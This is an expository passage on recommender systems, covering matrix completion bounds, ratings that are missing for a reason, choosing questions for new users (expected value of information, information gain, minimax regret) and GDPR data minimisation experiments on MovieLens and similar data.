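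The real result can be much better than the bound, because most errors in a table don't affect what the provider recommends. Consider the earlier population of four types and 100 items, in which every user departs from their type on a random 20 items. If each type likes half of the items, even a perfect table of type averages has a squared error of about 32%, far too high for the bound to guarantee anything. But if the provider recommends ten items that the user's type likes, the recommendation is bad only when all ten are among the user's 20 exceptions, which happens about once in 94 million cases. Much of this success comes from the lenient definition, which requires the user to like only one of the ten items. Any single one of them would disappoint 20% of users.

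For tables without clear types, Drineas and colleagues use the short questionnaires to place every user on the main dimensions, and the long ones to learn how each product's ratings depend on those dimensions. The provider has to know roughly how popular each product is, because it picks columns in proportion to their squared utilities. With $s$ long questionnaires and $c$ products on the short list, the expected error is at most that of the best rank-$k$ table plus

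$$\sqrt{\frac{k}{c}}+\frac{k}{s}$$

of the squared total. This bound is far too weak for the 80% example. With $k = 10$, an error below 0.01 would take a short list of more than 100,000 products, and the shop only sells 10,000.

### Filling in a table from scattered ratings

The provider may have scattered ratings instead of whole rows and columns. Filling in the rest is called matrix completion. Finding the table of lowest rank that agrees with the known ratings is NP-hard, so Candès and Recht (2008), in *Exact Matrix Completion via Convex Optimization*, instead minimised the sum of the layers' strengths, which a computer can do efficiently. They proved that if the known ratings are in random places, this method recovers most low-rank tables exactly, with high probability.

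Later work mostly reduced the number of ratings needed. Candès and Tao (2009), in *The Power of Convex Relaxation*, showed that no method can succeed with fewer than about $nr\log n$ ratings for an $n \times n$ table of rank $r$. The logarithm arises because random ratings often fall on users and products that already have some, so it takes more ratings to cover them all. Chen, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2013), in *Completing Any Low-rank Matrix, Provably*, came within a factor of $\log n$ of this limit, and *Optimal Matrix Completion* (2026) reached it up to a constant factor.

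| Result | Ratings needed, up to a constant factor | Share of the table for $n$ = 10,000 and $r$ = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Candès and Recht | $n^{1.2}\,r\log n$ | 2.9% |
| Candès and Tao | $nr\log^6 n$ | over 100% |
| Chen, Bhojanapalli and colleagues | $nr\log^2 n$ | 4.2% |
| *Optimal Matrix Completion* | $nr\log n$ | 0.46% |

The shares assume that every constant is 1 and that the table is as evenly spread as possible, so they are useful only for comparing the formulas. They also show that growth rates can be misleading. With equal constants, the 2009 formula requires fewer ratings than the 2008 one only if the table has more than about $10^{52}$ rows. The best formula requires 46 ratings per user in this example.

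Minimising the sum of strengths is slow for large tables. *Near-Optimal Nonconvex Matrix Completion* (2026) proves that faster methods, which adjust a low-rank table directly, can also succeed with a number of ratings nearly proportional to $n$ and $r$.

If users give fewer than $r$ ratings each, the provider can't complete the table, but it can still learn about the products. In *One-sided Matrix Completion from Two Observations Per Row*, Cao, Liang and Valiant (2023) ask each user to rate two random products. Multiplying the two ratings gives a noisy estimate of how similar the products are, and with enough users these estimates reveal the dimensions along which products differ. The number of users has to grow like $r^2 n\log n$, or about 170,000 for 1,000 products and five dimensions if the constant is 1. A provider could use such a survey in place of the 28-hour questionnaires, but it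 would still have to ask each person it wants to serve at least five questions, because two ratings can't determine five weights.

### Completing the table from comparisons

Park, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Preference Completion*, extended these results to pairwise comparisons. They assume that choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, that the underlying table of utilities is low-rank, and that no combination of user and product comes up much more often than average. The provider can then estimate how likely any user is to prefer any product to any other from about

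$$r\left(1+\frac{n}{m}\right)\log^2(m+n)$$

comparisons per user. For 100,000 users, 10,000 products and rank 5, this is about 740 if the constant is 1, against some 460,000 if the provider studied each user in isolation. Park and colleagues also prove that about $r(1+n/m)$ comparisons per user are unavoidable, which is between five and six in this example. The guarantee concerns the average error over all users and pairs, so the predictions could still be poor for a few users, or among the top products.

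Gölz and colleagues proved that, without shared structure, a single comparison per user isn't even enough to find the option with the highest average utility. Aiyer and Shao found that the provider can rank the options if users repeat their comparisons (*How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, 2026). The worst-case number of repeats per user and task grows like $\log(1/\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the gap in average utility the provider has to detect. A randomised version needs only a constant number on average.

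### Rare types and too few dimensions

Completing a table from random ratings works only if the information is spread across many cells. Candès and Recht give the example of a table with a single 1 and zeros everywhere else. A provider that sees 90% of the cells still has a 10% chance of seeing only zeros.

The table's coherence measures how unevenly its information is spread, and is 1 if the spread is as even as possible. If users fall into exact types, the coherence on the user side is the average size of a type divided by the size of the smallest. With five types among 10,000 users, the average is 2,000, so a type with only 100 members raises the coherence to 20. The number of ratings per user in *Optimal Matrix Completion* is proportional to the coherence, so it rises from 46 to about 920. With 46 ratings each, the 100 members would supply 4,600 ratings for 10,000 products, and about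 63% of the products would get no rating from anyone of that type.

Asking everyone 920 questions is wasteful when only 100 people have rare tastes. Chen, Bhojanapalli and colleagues prove that about $nr\log^2 n$ ratings are enough for any low-rank table, however uneven, if the provider asks more about unusual users and unusual products. To find the unusual products, they first ask a few users about every product, much as Drineas and colleagues do. To find the unusual users, they suggest asking some of the questions at random and using the answers to decide whom to ask more. In their simulations, this did about as well as knowing the unusual users and products from the start.

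A provider that keeps asking at random may conclude that minority users like none of the items. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) analyses a provider that always adopts the lowest-rank table of ratings consistent with its data. When the population consists of a majority and a minority, the provider estimates the minority's ratings as zero.

The provider can cause similar damage by assuming too few dimensions. With only one, each user has a single number, and only its sign affects the ranking. Every user therefore gets either the popularity ranking or its reverse, according to *Curse of "Low" Dimensionality in Recommender Systems* (2023). Models with a few more dimensions can score well on ranking quality and still recommend similar, popular products to everyone. Users then mostly rate those products, so the provider never collects the data that would reveal their individual tastes.

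### Ratings that are missing for a reason

People don't choose what to rate at random. *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (Marlin, Zemel and colleagues, 2012) reports a 2006 survey of 5,400 users of Yahoo!'s LaunchCast internet radio. Of these users, 94% said they "very often" rated songs they loved, compared with 78% for songs they hated and 37% for songs they felt neutral about.

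The researchers then asked each user to rate ten randomly chosen songs, with a 30-second clip of each. Ratings of four and five stars were far rarer than among the songs users had chosen to rate. For a separate group of 400 users, the researchers estimated how likely a rating was to appear in the database, depending on its value:

| Stars | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the rating is in the database | 1.4% | 1.1% | 2.7% | 6.3% | 22.5% |

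If equal numbers of users would give a song each rating from one to five stars, its true average is 3, but these chances would produce an average of 4.4 in the database.

This bias also makes predictions less accurate. The researchers trained a model on about 218,000 ratings that users had chosen to give, and tested it on 50,000 ratings of random songs. Its predictions were off by 1.21 stars on average. When they added the chances in the table to the model, the error fell to 0.71. A few thousand answers about random songs therefore corrected much of the bias in a far larger database. When the model learned the chances mostly from the biased ratings, its error fell by much less.

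A common correction is to weight each rating by the inverse of its chance of appearing. With the LaunchCast figures, a one-star rating would count about 71 times and a five-star rating about 4 times, so a few unusual one-star ratings could dominate the result. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy Matrix Completion under Informative Missingness*, warn that such weights are unreliable when the provider sees only a small part of the table. They instead fit two low-rank tables together, one for the ratings and one for whether each rating exists. Some dimensions affect both tables and others only one. For example, a film's availability on a streaming service affects whether people rate it but not how much they like it. In simulations and on real data, their method predicted missing ratings better than the alternatives they tested.

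These corrections are harder if some ratings can never appear, for example because people only watch their favourite genres. Agarwal, Dahleh and colleagues (2026) address this case in *Synthetic Nearest Neighbors*. To predict Ann's rating of a film, they find a group of people who all rated that film and the same set of other films, which Ann also rated. They work out which weighted mix of the group's ratings best reproduces Ann's ratings of the shared films, then apply the same weights to the group's ratings of the new film. This requires Ann's tastes to be a combination of theirs, which the provider can't check directly. In a simulation where everyone rated a core set of films and otherwise only their preferred genres, the method had a lower average error than two standard methods, but its accuracy varied more from trial to trial.

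The questionnaires of Drineas and colleagues create such comparison users. The people who answered the long questionnaire have rated every product, and everybody else has rated the short list, so the provider can always compare the two groups on the products in that list. This works only if people can rate what the provider asks about. Users can judge a song from a 30-second clip, but it is harder for them to rate a film or novel they don't know. If they skip those titles, their choices again determine which ratings are missing.

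## Choosing the next question for a new user of a film recommender

A new viewer on a film site can rate only films they have seen, and will rate few of those. The film recommender MovieLens used to make newcomers rate 15 films before they could use the site. According to GroupLens' *Onboarding New Users in Recommender Systems*, this usually took over five minutes, and some people gave up before reaching the home page. Such a site can't give newcomers a questionnaire that takes hours, but it can use earlier users' ratings to work out which answers would help most.

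### Fixed lists of popular or divisive films

The simplest method is to show every newcomer the same list. Most people can rate popular films, but if nearly everyone likes *Titanic*, the provider learns little when one more person likes it. Divisive films tell it more. Rashid, Albert and colleagues, in *Getting to Know You* (2002), measured how divisive a film is by the entropy of its ratings,

$$H = -\sum_{s} p_s \log_2 p_s,$$

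where $p_s$ is the share of raters who gave the film $s$ stars. Entropy is zero if all raters agree, and about 2.3 bits if all five ratings are equally common.

In a pilot study, a list ordered by entropy alone proved unusable because two users each had to look through several hundred films before finding ten they could rate. Obscure films can also have high entropy by chance. A film with only two ratings, one star and five stars, has an entropy of 1 bit, but two ratings are hardly evidence that it divides audiences.

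The researchers therefore multiplied a film's entropy by the chance that a user can rate it, which gives the expected number of bits per film shown. Suppose 60% of users have seen a film and 90% of those liked it. If ratings are only likes or dislikes, the film's entropy is 0.47 bits, so showing it yields 0.28 bits on average. A film that splits its audience evenly but that only 2% have seen yields 0.02 bits. In the MovieLens data, popularity varied so much that ranking films by this product gave almost the same list as ranking them by popularity alone. Taking the logarithm of the number of ratings gave entropy more influence, but the score no longer has a clear meaning.

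Rashid and colleagues simulated sign-ups using the ratings of 7,335 MovieLens users, each of whom had rated at least 200 of 4,117 films. They presented 30, 45, 60 or 90 films, counted how many the user had rated, and used those ratings to predict the user's other ratings. They then tested three strategies for choosing films on more than 300 real newcomers. The choice of strategy significantly affected sign-up effort and prediction accuracy. The simulated users were probably easier to serve than typical newcomers, since people who have rated 200 films will recognise more films on any list.

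After the first rating, one of the strategies adapts to the user by showing films that people with similar viewing histories have also seen. This saves the user effort, but people mostly watch films they expect to like, and the average MovieLens rating was close to 4 out of 5. The provider may therefore collect mostly high ratings and learn little about what the user dislikes.

### Interviews that branch

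An interview can also use the viewer's opinion of each film to choose which film to ask about next. Suppose one film separates action fans from comedy fans, a second divides only the action fans, and a third divides only the comedy fans. A fixed questionnaire must ask everyone about all three films to find their groups, but an interview needs to ask each person about only two.

In 2011, Golbandi and colleagues built adaptive interviews using decision trees, in which each possible answer leads to a different next question. Sepliarskaia, Kiseleva and colleagues (2018) note in *Preference Elicitation as an Optimization Problem* that such methods usually give better results than fixed questionnaires but can need a lot of memory. With three possible answers (liked it, disliked it, haven't seen it), a five-question interview needs a tree of 121 questions, and a ten-question interview needs 29,524.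 The longer tree has 59,049 endpoints, so even with a database of 90,000 earlier users, recommendations based only on the users at the same endpoint would rely on fewer than two people on average.

### A fixed questionnaire chosen by optimisation

Sepliarskaia and colleagues kept the questionnaire fixed and chose its questions more carefully. Each question asks which of two films the user prefers, or whether they like both equally. They assume a low-rank model trained on earlier users, in which each film $i$ has a short list of numbers $v_i$ and each user has a weight for each number. Apart from the films' general popularity, a given user's preference between films $i$ and $j$ depends only on $v_i - v_j$.

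The aim is to predict the viewer's preferences between all pairs of films with the least expected squared error. If the columns of $V$ are the differences for the pairs in the questionnaire, this amounts to minimising

$$\operatorname{tr}\big[(VV^{T}+\varepsilon I)^{-1}\big],$$

where tr adds up the diagonal entries of the matrix, $I$ is the identity matrix and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny positive number. The expression is large if the questionnaire neglects some dimension of taste. For example, suppose films differ only in action and humour, and $\varepsilon$ is 0.01. Two questions about pairs that differ by 1 in action and not at all in humour give 1/2.01 + 1/0.01, or about 100. Replacing one of them with a pair that differs by 1 in humour alone reduces the total to about 2. The method therefore picks pairs that differ as much as possible in ways the earlier questions left out.

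The researchers tested it on 10 million MovieLens ratings of 11,785 films by 89,169 users, and on 3.2 million book ratings derived from Amazon reviews. In each of ten runs, they treated 1,000 users as newcomers and measured the share of the top ten recommendations that each user liked. With real ratings, even a perfect ranking scored only 0.71 for films and 0.90 for books, because some users liked fewer than ten of the available items.

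For films, the choice of questions made no significant difference with fewer than five questions. Recommending popular films already worked well, so a few answers could improve the recommendations only slightly. With longer questionnaires, the optimised one did best in almost every comparison. For books, it needed only five questions to match the other methods after more than 15. But in that test the researchers generated the answers from the same low-rank model they had used to choose the questions. When they inferred the answers from real ratings, the optimised questionnaire also needed more than 15 questions to come close to the maximum.

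The fixed questionnaire also outperformed two adaptive methods. One minimised a measure of uncertainty only loosely related to the errors that mattered, and the other asked only about items the user was predicted to like. Adapting the questions to the user's answers therefore doesn't guarantee a better result if the method optimises for the wrong thing. The optimised questionnaire's objective is also questionable, since it weights a pair of films the viewer would never watch as heavily as a pair of likely favourites.

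### The expected value of a question

Boutilier, Zemel and Marlin, in *Active Collaborative Filtering* (2003), instead judged each question by how much it should improve the film the provider recommends. If $u(x)$ is the viewer's utility for film $x$, and $r$ runs over the possible answers to question $q$, the expected value of information is

$$\text{EVOI}(q)=\sum_r P(r)\,\max_x \mathbb{E}[u(x)\mid r]\;-\;\max_x \mathbb{E}[u(x)].$$

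The sum is the average expected utility of the best recommendation after hearing the answer. The last term is the expected utility of the best recommendation without asking the question.

Suppose a viewer is equally likely to be an action fan or a comedy fan. Film A is worth 10 to an action fan and 0 to a comedy fan, while film B is worth 4 to an action fan and 8 to a comedy fan. If the provider asks no question, A has an expected utility of 5 and B has 6, so it recommends B. If the provider knew which kind of fan each viewer was, it would recommend A to action fans and B to comedy fans, for an average utility of 9.

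Suppose the provider asks which kind of film the viewer prefers, and 80% of answers are correct. After the answer "action", A has an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 = 8 and B has 4.8. After "comedy", B has 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 4 = 7.2 and A has 2. Each answer is equally likely, so recommending the better film after each one gives an average of 7.6. The question raises expected utility by 1.6, which is 53% of the gap of 3 between no information and full information.

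Whether to ask a similar question again depends on the first answer. If the viewer said "action", a contradictory second answer would make the two types equally likely again and switch the recommendation back to B, so a second question is worth 0.32. If the viewer said "comedy", the provider would recommend B whatever the second answer was, so a second question is worth nothing.

Even then, two more questions together would be worth something, although either alone is worth zero. If both answers were "action", the chance that the viewer is an action fan would rise to 80%, and the provider would switch to A. This happens 16% of the time and gains 3.2 each time, so the pair is worth about 0.5. Boutilier and colleagues acknowledge this weakness of looking only one question ahead. Planning whole sequences would avoid it, but quickly requires too much computation.

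The one-step method was tested on ratings from EachMovie, an early film recommender with a scale from 1 to 6. The tests used 1,003 films and 5,831 users, with 1,000 users set aside for testing in each of five runs. The main model divides films among 12 types and allows four attitudes to each type, so it can describe nearly 17 million combinations of attitudes. Given between one and ten of a test user's ratings, each method chose one more to reveal and then recommended a film. The user's rating of that film was compared with the user's highest rating among the remaining films.

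Choosing the question by its expected value reduced this loss more than choosing at random, especially when the provider knew only a few ratings. Choosing the film with the highest entropy did about as well as choosing at random. The average improvement from a question never exceeded about 0.12 rating points, partly because, for many users, no question had much value. A real provider could stop asking those users and save its questions for others. The test doesn't show how much a whole interview would gain, because the researchers measured each question separately. They were also limited to asking about films the user had rated.

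### Information gain

Information gain measures how much a question should reduce uncertainty about the user:

$$\text{IG}(q)=H(w)-\sum_r P(r)\,H(w\mid r).$$

Here $w$ is the user's tastes, and $H$ is again entropy, now of the provider's beliefs about those tastes. In the example with films A and B, the provider starts with 1 bit of uncertainty about the viewer's type. An answer that is correct 80% of the time leaves 0.72 bits, so the provider gains 0.28 bits by asking the question.

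Information gain can rank a question highly even when the answer would not change any decision. Suppose half of the action fans and half of the comedy fans like film C, which is worth 3 to them and 0 to the others. A question about film C that everyone answers correctly gains a full bit, so a provider using information gain would ask it first. But film B is worth at least 4 to everyone, so the provider would never recommend C, and the question's expected value is zero. Vendrov and colleagues make the general objection that often only a small part of the information about a user affects the recommendation, though they grant that information gain is often easier to compute.

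After the viewer has answered "comedy", information gain does better than the expected value of the next question. Repeating the question still gains 0.18 bits, so a provider using information gain would keep asking and might discover that the first answer was wrong, while a provider using only expected value would stop.

Entropy's poor result in the EachMovie test is not evidence against information gain. Rashid and colleagues' entropy measures how much viewers disagree about a film, whatever the cause. If viewers rated a film almost at random, its entropy would be high, but its information gain would be close to zero because the ratings would be almost unrelated to the viewers' tastes.

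### Minimax regret

Both measures require the provider to know how common different tastes are. A film site can estimate this from earlier users, but a new shop may have no such data. Minimax regret needs only a set $W$ of tastes that the user might have. The maximum regret of recommending $x$ is the most the user could lose by not getting their best option $y$:

$$\text{MR}(x;W)=\max_{w\in W}\ \max_{y}\ [u(y;w)-u(x;w)].$$

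The provider recommends the option with the smallest maximum regret. It can also choose the question that leaves the smallest regret after the least helpful answer:

$$\min_q\ \max_r\ \min_x\ \text{MR}(x;W_r),$$

where $W_r$ contains the tastes consistent with answer $r$.

Recommending film A could leave a comedy fan with a regret of 8, and recommending film B could leave an action fan with a regret of 6, so the provider recommends B to keep the maximum regret lower. A correct answer about the viewer's type would reduce the regret to zero. But if one answer in five is wrong, no answer rules out either type, and the maximum regret stays at 6 however often the provider asks. In *On the Equivalence of Optimal Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Query Sets*, Viappiani and Boutilier (2020) call this inability to handle noisy answers the method's main limitation.

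The approaches are compared using an example of five items with two attributes. If the items are films and the attributes are action and humour, the viewer gives each attribute a weight between 0 and 1, and the two weights add up to 1. The expected utilities are calculated assuming that every possible weight for action is equally likely.

| Film | Action | Humour | Expected utility | Maximum regret |
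|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.35 | 0.68 | 0.515 | 0.65 |
| Q | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.550 | 0.55 |
| R | 0 | 0.75 | 0.375 | 1.00 |
| S | 1.00 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.75 |
| T | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.400 | 0.50 |

A provider that maximises expected utility recommends Q, while one that minimises maximum regret recommends T. No set of weights makes T a viewer's favourite, and its expected utility is the second lowest of the five. The second provider chooses it only because no viewer can lose more than 0.5 by watching it instead of their favourite. Minimising maximum regret makes more sense for an expensive purchase than for an evening's film.

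### The best films to recommend are also the best to ask about

Most sites recommend several films at once, and the viewer's choice among them also provides information about their preferences. In *Recommendation Sets and Choice Queries*, Viappiani and Boutilier (2011) proved that under certain conditions the best set of films to recommend is also the best set to ask about. Under those conditions, a provider doesn't need one set of safe films for recommending and another of contrasting films for learning what the viewer likes.

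In the example with five films, the best pair to recommend is P and S. If the viewer picks the one they prefer, their expected utility is 0.674, compared with 0.550 for Q alone. Asking which of the two they prefer is also the best question, and it raises the expected utility of the provider's next recommendation to 0.674. Full knowledge of the viewer's weights would raise it to about 0.684 on average, so one correctly answered comparison closes 92% of the gap. The pair is also best by minimax regret, and reduces the maximum regret from 0.5 to 0.07. It includes neither Q nor T, the two best films to recommend alone.

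The proof shows that the best question and the best recommendation set are worth the same. Any set of films is worth at least as much when used as a question as when used as a recommendation, because after the viewer picks a film, the provider can recommend that film or something better. Conversely, replacing each film in the best question with the one the provider would recommend if the viewer picked it gives a new set. A viewer who chooses freely from this set does at least as well as if the provider had assigned them one of its films, so this recommendation set is worth at least as much as the best question.

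The theorem compares sets of the same size and considers only the next recommendation, so it doesn't show that the set is the best start to a long interview. It also assumes that users always pick the option they prefer. The result still holds if each inferior option has the same small chance of being picked, as long as the provider may also use smaller sets. The regret version doesn't allow for errors.

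Under the Bradley–Terry model, the best set to recommend is nearly the best question, but not always the best. For pairs, the shortfall is at most about $0.28/\beta$, where $\beta$ measures how sharply choices follow utility. With $\beta = 10$, P and S are still the best pair for both purposes, and asking about them closes about 83% of the gap to full information. With $\beta = 1$, a viewer picks a film whose utility is higher by 0.5 only 62% of the time. P and Q are now the best pair to recommend and R and S the best pair to ask about, but asking about R and S closes only about 15% of the gap. The bound is useless here because 0.28 is about twice the whole gap.

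Where the theorem applies, each screen can show real films that the viewer might want to watch, and the viewer can choose one to watch at any time, so the provider doesn't have to decide when to stop asking and start recommending. The provider also never needs to ask about imaginary films, because some set of real ones is always at least as informative.

The result also saves computing time. To evaluate a set as a question, the provider must find the best recommendation after every possible answer, but to evaluate it as a recommendation, the provider needs to consider only the films in the set. In a test with 506 options, Viappiani and Boutilier needed two weeks to find the best set by evaluating sets as questions and two days by evaluating them as recommendations. Building the set greedily, one option at a time, took 0.93 seconds. If answers are error-free, this greedy method guarantees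 at least 75% of the best possible expected utility for pairs and at least 63% for larger sets. Query iteration, which repeatedly replaces the films in a set as in the proof, took only 0.05 seconds.

### Searching a million books with gradients

Even query iteration must go through the whole catalogue at every step, and a catalogue of a million books has about 500 billion possible pairs. Vendrov and colleagues avoid most of this search by temporarily letting the attributes of the items in a question take any values, whether or not matching books exist. They start from a rough guess and use gradient ascent, which repeatedly makes small changes to the attributes to increase the question's expected value. Standard software for training neural networks can do this quickly.

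The resulting items usually don't exist, so the provider works out what it would recommend after each possible answer and asks about those recommendations instead. It doesn't simply substitute the nearest real items, because they might differ only in some uninformative respect. Viappiani and Boutilier proved that, if users answer without error, replacing the original items with these recommendations doesn't lower the question's value.

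Choosing a set of five from a million books on the Goodreads website took 17.6 seconds with the greedy method and 1 second with the fastest gradient method. A visitor might wait one second for a question but probably not 17. For a catalogue of 1,682 films, the greedy method took 0.04 seconds and was faster than the gradient methods, while checking every pair took over a day.

The gradient methods were faster, but on the Goodreads data their first question had an expected value about 15% lower than that from the other methods. For the 1,682 films, the best gradient method reduced the average regret from just under 0.3 to 0.03 with six pairwise comparisons, which closes about 90% of the gap to the full-information benchmark of zero regret. When each question offered five films instead of two, three or four questions were enough.

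A much simpler rule needed only five comparisons to reach the same regret. It picks two users at random from those who fit the answers so far, and asks the new user to choose between those two users' favourite films. Checking every pair and choosing the one with the highest expected value reduced regret most over the first two questions but then lost its lead, probably because this method accounts for only the next question. The new users in all these tests were simulated, with tastes drawn from the provider's model and answers that followed the Bradley–Terry formula, so real people would probably need more questions.

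### Rare purchases and short lists of attributes

People watch films often enough to leave a history, but they may buy a laptop or a car only once in several years. The provider can learn little about what they need from their ratings of other products, so it has to ask about attributes such as price and size. Decision analysts developed precise ways to measure preferences for such high-stakes choices. In one, the standard gamble, people choose between a certain outcome and a lottery over better and worse ones. Viappiani and Boutilier argue that users find these questions difficult, and that the extra precision may not improve the decision enough to justify the effort.

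A laptop example shows why the provider should ask about contrasting products. Half of the buyers are video editors who care only about processor speed, and the other half are travellers who care only about battery life. Two moderate laptops score 0.6 on one attribute and 0.5 on the other, and two extreme ones score 1 and 0.05. In each pair, one laptop is better on speed and the other on battery life. Each moderate laptop has a higher expected utility than each extreme one, 0.55 against 0.525, so a shop that lists its products by expected utility would put the two moderate laptops first. But if the shop shows those two, buyers get only 0.6, whereas if it shows both extreme ones, every buyer finds a laptop worth 1.

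Many products have dozens of attributes, which makes complete descriptions tiring to compare. Vendrov and colleagues therefore also let the provider ask about only a few attributes, such as whether the user prefers comedy or drama, all else being equal. They tested this with 10,307 films described by 100 tags. For questions about a single tag, the gradient method found questions nearly as good as the best possible one when the user had few options to choose from. The greedy method did better when there were more options and several tags.

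The most informative tags aren't always ones people would use. The method often asked about "predictable", for example, but people who enjoy predictable films probably wouldn't describe their taste that way. A "no" could mean the viewer dislikes the word rather than the films.

A viewer may care about only a few tags, but the provider doesn't know which ones. If a viewer cares about exactly five of the 100 tags, there are about 75 million possible combinations. If all of them were equally likely, finding the right one would take up to 27 yes/no questions, even if the questions were perfectly chosen. That is far fewer than asking about every tag, but still too many for a newcomer. Letting viewers name the five tags themselves could replace most of these questions, if they know what influences their choices.

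### Preferences that form during the interview

All of these methods assume that the viewer already has preferences and that the questions reveal them. Research in behavioural economics suggests that people often construct some of their preferences while choosing. Someone who has never thought about whether they prefer long films may form an opinion only because the site asks. This makes the full-information benchmark unclear, since a different interview could have produced different preferences.

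Viappiani and Boutilier accept that users may form preferences while answering questions, and they think recommenders have an important role in helping users discover what they want. They argue that a provider still has to find out what those preferences are, however they arose. They also ask users to compare options instead of giving exact utilities, and they allow for errors in the answers.

Questions can push answers in a particular direction, and allowing for random errors doesn't correct this. Sepliarskaia and colleagues cite evidence that people tend to rate an item lower when the one before it deserved a very high rating. If every new user sees the same list in the same order, this error affects all of them in the same way and doesn't average out. Randomising the order would prevent that and let the provider measure the effect by comparing users who saw the same film at different points.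 An adaptive interview makes this comparison harder because earlier answers determine which films come next.

If the provider shows several real films and lets the viewer choose, it doesn't have to treat the viewer's earlier answers as final. But those answers still limit which films the viewer can choose from. Asking afterwards how much the viewer enjoyed the film would give the provider evidence that depends less on the wording and order of its questions.

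## How much personal data a recommender can do without

A film site may hold hundreds of ratings from one user and need only a few of them. European law limits how much of this data the site may keep. Article 5 of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, requires providers to collect personal data only for specified purposes. Under paragraph 1(c), the data must also be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for those purposes, a principle called data minimisation. A provider therefore can't collect data merely because it might be useful one day, according to *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025). The UK's privacy regulator, the ICO, advises organisations to identify the minimum they need and hold no more.

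A shop needs an address to deliver a parcel, but a recommender can work without any personal data by showing everyone the same popular films. Personal data only improves the recommendations. Biega, Potash and colleagues (2020), in *Operationalizing the Legal Principle of Data Minimization for Personalization*, argue that "improving user experience" is generally too vague to count as a purpose under the GDPR. They suggest tying the purpose to a measure of performance, so that data counts as necessary if the recommendations would get too much worse without it.

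### Average loss and individual loss

Suppose the provider keeps $k$ ratings from each user. Let $E_u(k)$ be the error of its predictions for user $u$, and $\lambda$ the largest acceptable increase in error. Biega and colleagues consider two definitions of the necessary amount. The provider can look for the smallest $k$ that satisfies

$$\text{average}_u\,[E_u(k)-E_u(\text{full})]\le\lambda,$$

or for the smallest $k$ that satisfies

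$$E_u(k)-E_u(\text{full})\le\lambda\quad\text{for every user } u.$$

If withholding data raises the error by 0.3 for 10% of users and doesn't affect the rest, the average increase is 0.03. With $\lambda$ at 0.05, withholding the data is acceptable under the first definition but not the second. Both definitions use the user's full history as the benchmark, which is less demanding than complete knowledge of their preferences.

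The researchers tested this on about 2,500 MovieLens users who had each rated at least 45 films. The recommender could use every rating from 70% of the users. For each of the others, the researchers set aside 30% of the ratings for testing and gave the recommender between 1 and 100 of the rest. They picked these ratings at random or by a simple rule, such as taking the most recent ones, those for the user's favourite films, or those for the films that most other people had rated.

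One recommender predicted ratings from the 30 most similar users, and the other used a low-rank model. The table shows their root-mean-square error, which measures the typical error in stars and gives extra weight to large mistakes.

| Ratings kept | Share withheld | Similar users, random ratings | Similar users, most-rated films | Low-rank, random ratings | Low-rank, favourites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
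| 1 | 99% | 1.062 | 1.064 | 0.876 | 0.886 |
| 3 | 96% | 1.051 | 1.007 | 0.861 | 0.913 |
| 7 | 90% | 1.013 | 0.966 | 0.843 | 0.974 |
| 15 | 79% | 0.963 | 0.935 | 0.828 | 0.999 |
| All | 0% | 0.915 | 0.915 | 0.818 | 0.818 |

With the low-rank model, withholding 90% of a user's ratings increased the error by only 0.025 stars. Biega and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from such small differences, because 61% of the ratings in their data are 3, 3.5 or 4 stars, so even a crude guess is rarely far off. Going from one rating to the full history reduced the error by just 0.058 stars, so withholding 90% of the ratings loses 43% of that improvement.

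The answer also depends on the measure. The researchers scored each recommender's top ten films with NDCG, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises mistakes more heavily near the top of the list. The low-rank model scored 0.793 with either one random rating or all of them, probably because the ranking relied mostly on how well people in general liked each film. By this measure, almost the whole history is unnecessary, but by the error in stars, even 15 ratings are significantly worse than the full history.

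Keeping more of a user's ratings can make a recommender less accurate if they are all favourites. When the low-rank model was given only favourites, its error rose from 0.886 with one rating to 0.999 with 15, probably because it had no information about what the user disliked. The recommender based on similar users did slightly better with favourites than with random ratings in most cases, so which ratings a provider should keep depends on its algorithm.

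These reductions also depend on other people's data. Because 70% of the users supplied all their ratings, withholding 90% of the other users' ratings removed only about a fifth of the ratings available to the recommender. Biega and colleagues assume that a company collects or buys this background data, perhaps in a market without data-minimisation rules.

### Users who lose when the average barely changes

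If three users have errors of 0.5, 0.9 and 1.3, and withholding data changes these to 1.3, 0.9 and 0.5, the average and the spread stay the same while the first user's error more than doubles. Biega and colleagues found a milder version of this, in which the overall distribution of errors looked similar after they withheld data but some individuals got much worse predictions. Part of the change was probably noise, since a typical user had only about 18 test ratings.

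The researchers used six characteristics, including how many films a user had rated, how popular those films were and how similar the user was to others, to try to predict who would lose most. For the recommender based on similar users, these characteristics explained at most about 10% of the variation in losses. A provider would therefore struggle to work out in advance whose data it should keep.

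The users who tended to lose most when data was withheld were those with the lowest errors on full data, which means the system had been serving them well. Some of them may simply have had test ratings that were easy to predict. Biega and colleagues take the losses as a sign that withholding data does most harm to users the system already serves badly, but that doesn't fit these users' low errors.

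The concern about minorities is better founded. As in matrix completion, users with rare tastes may have to reveal more than others to get equally good recommendations. Requiring the same quality for everyone would then give minorities less privacy, while requiring the same amount of data from everyone would give them worse recommendations. The GDPR's requirement that data be adequate can even justify collecting more data about an underrepresented group.

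### How a small change in the target changes what is necessary

Leysen, Favier and Goethals (2025), in *What Data is Really Necessary?*, searched for the smallest part of each user's history that would preserve a chosen percentage of the ranking score, so the amount of data could vary between users. They tested two recommenders that work from similarities between items, ItemKNN and the more accurate EASE, on data about which films people liked and which songs they played. The table shows the smallest share of the histories that any of their search methods kept.

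| Data set | EASE, 98% of score | EASE, 100% of score | ItemKNN, 98% of score | ItemKNN, 100% of score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netflix | 49.3% | 98.5% | 27.0% | 92.5% |
| MovieLens | 60.8% | 98.7% | 15.5% | 99.9% |
| Million Song | 67.3% | 97.8% | 49.1% | 88.2% |

A provider using EASE on the Netflix data could thus say that half of its data is necessary, or nearly all of it, depending on whether it accepts a 2% loss. ItemKNN needs less data to get close to its own best score, but that score is lower. On Netflix, EASE scored 0.375 with half of the data, while ItemKNN scored 0.324 with all of it. A rule that favoured the recommender needing the least data could therefore make recommendations worse.

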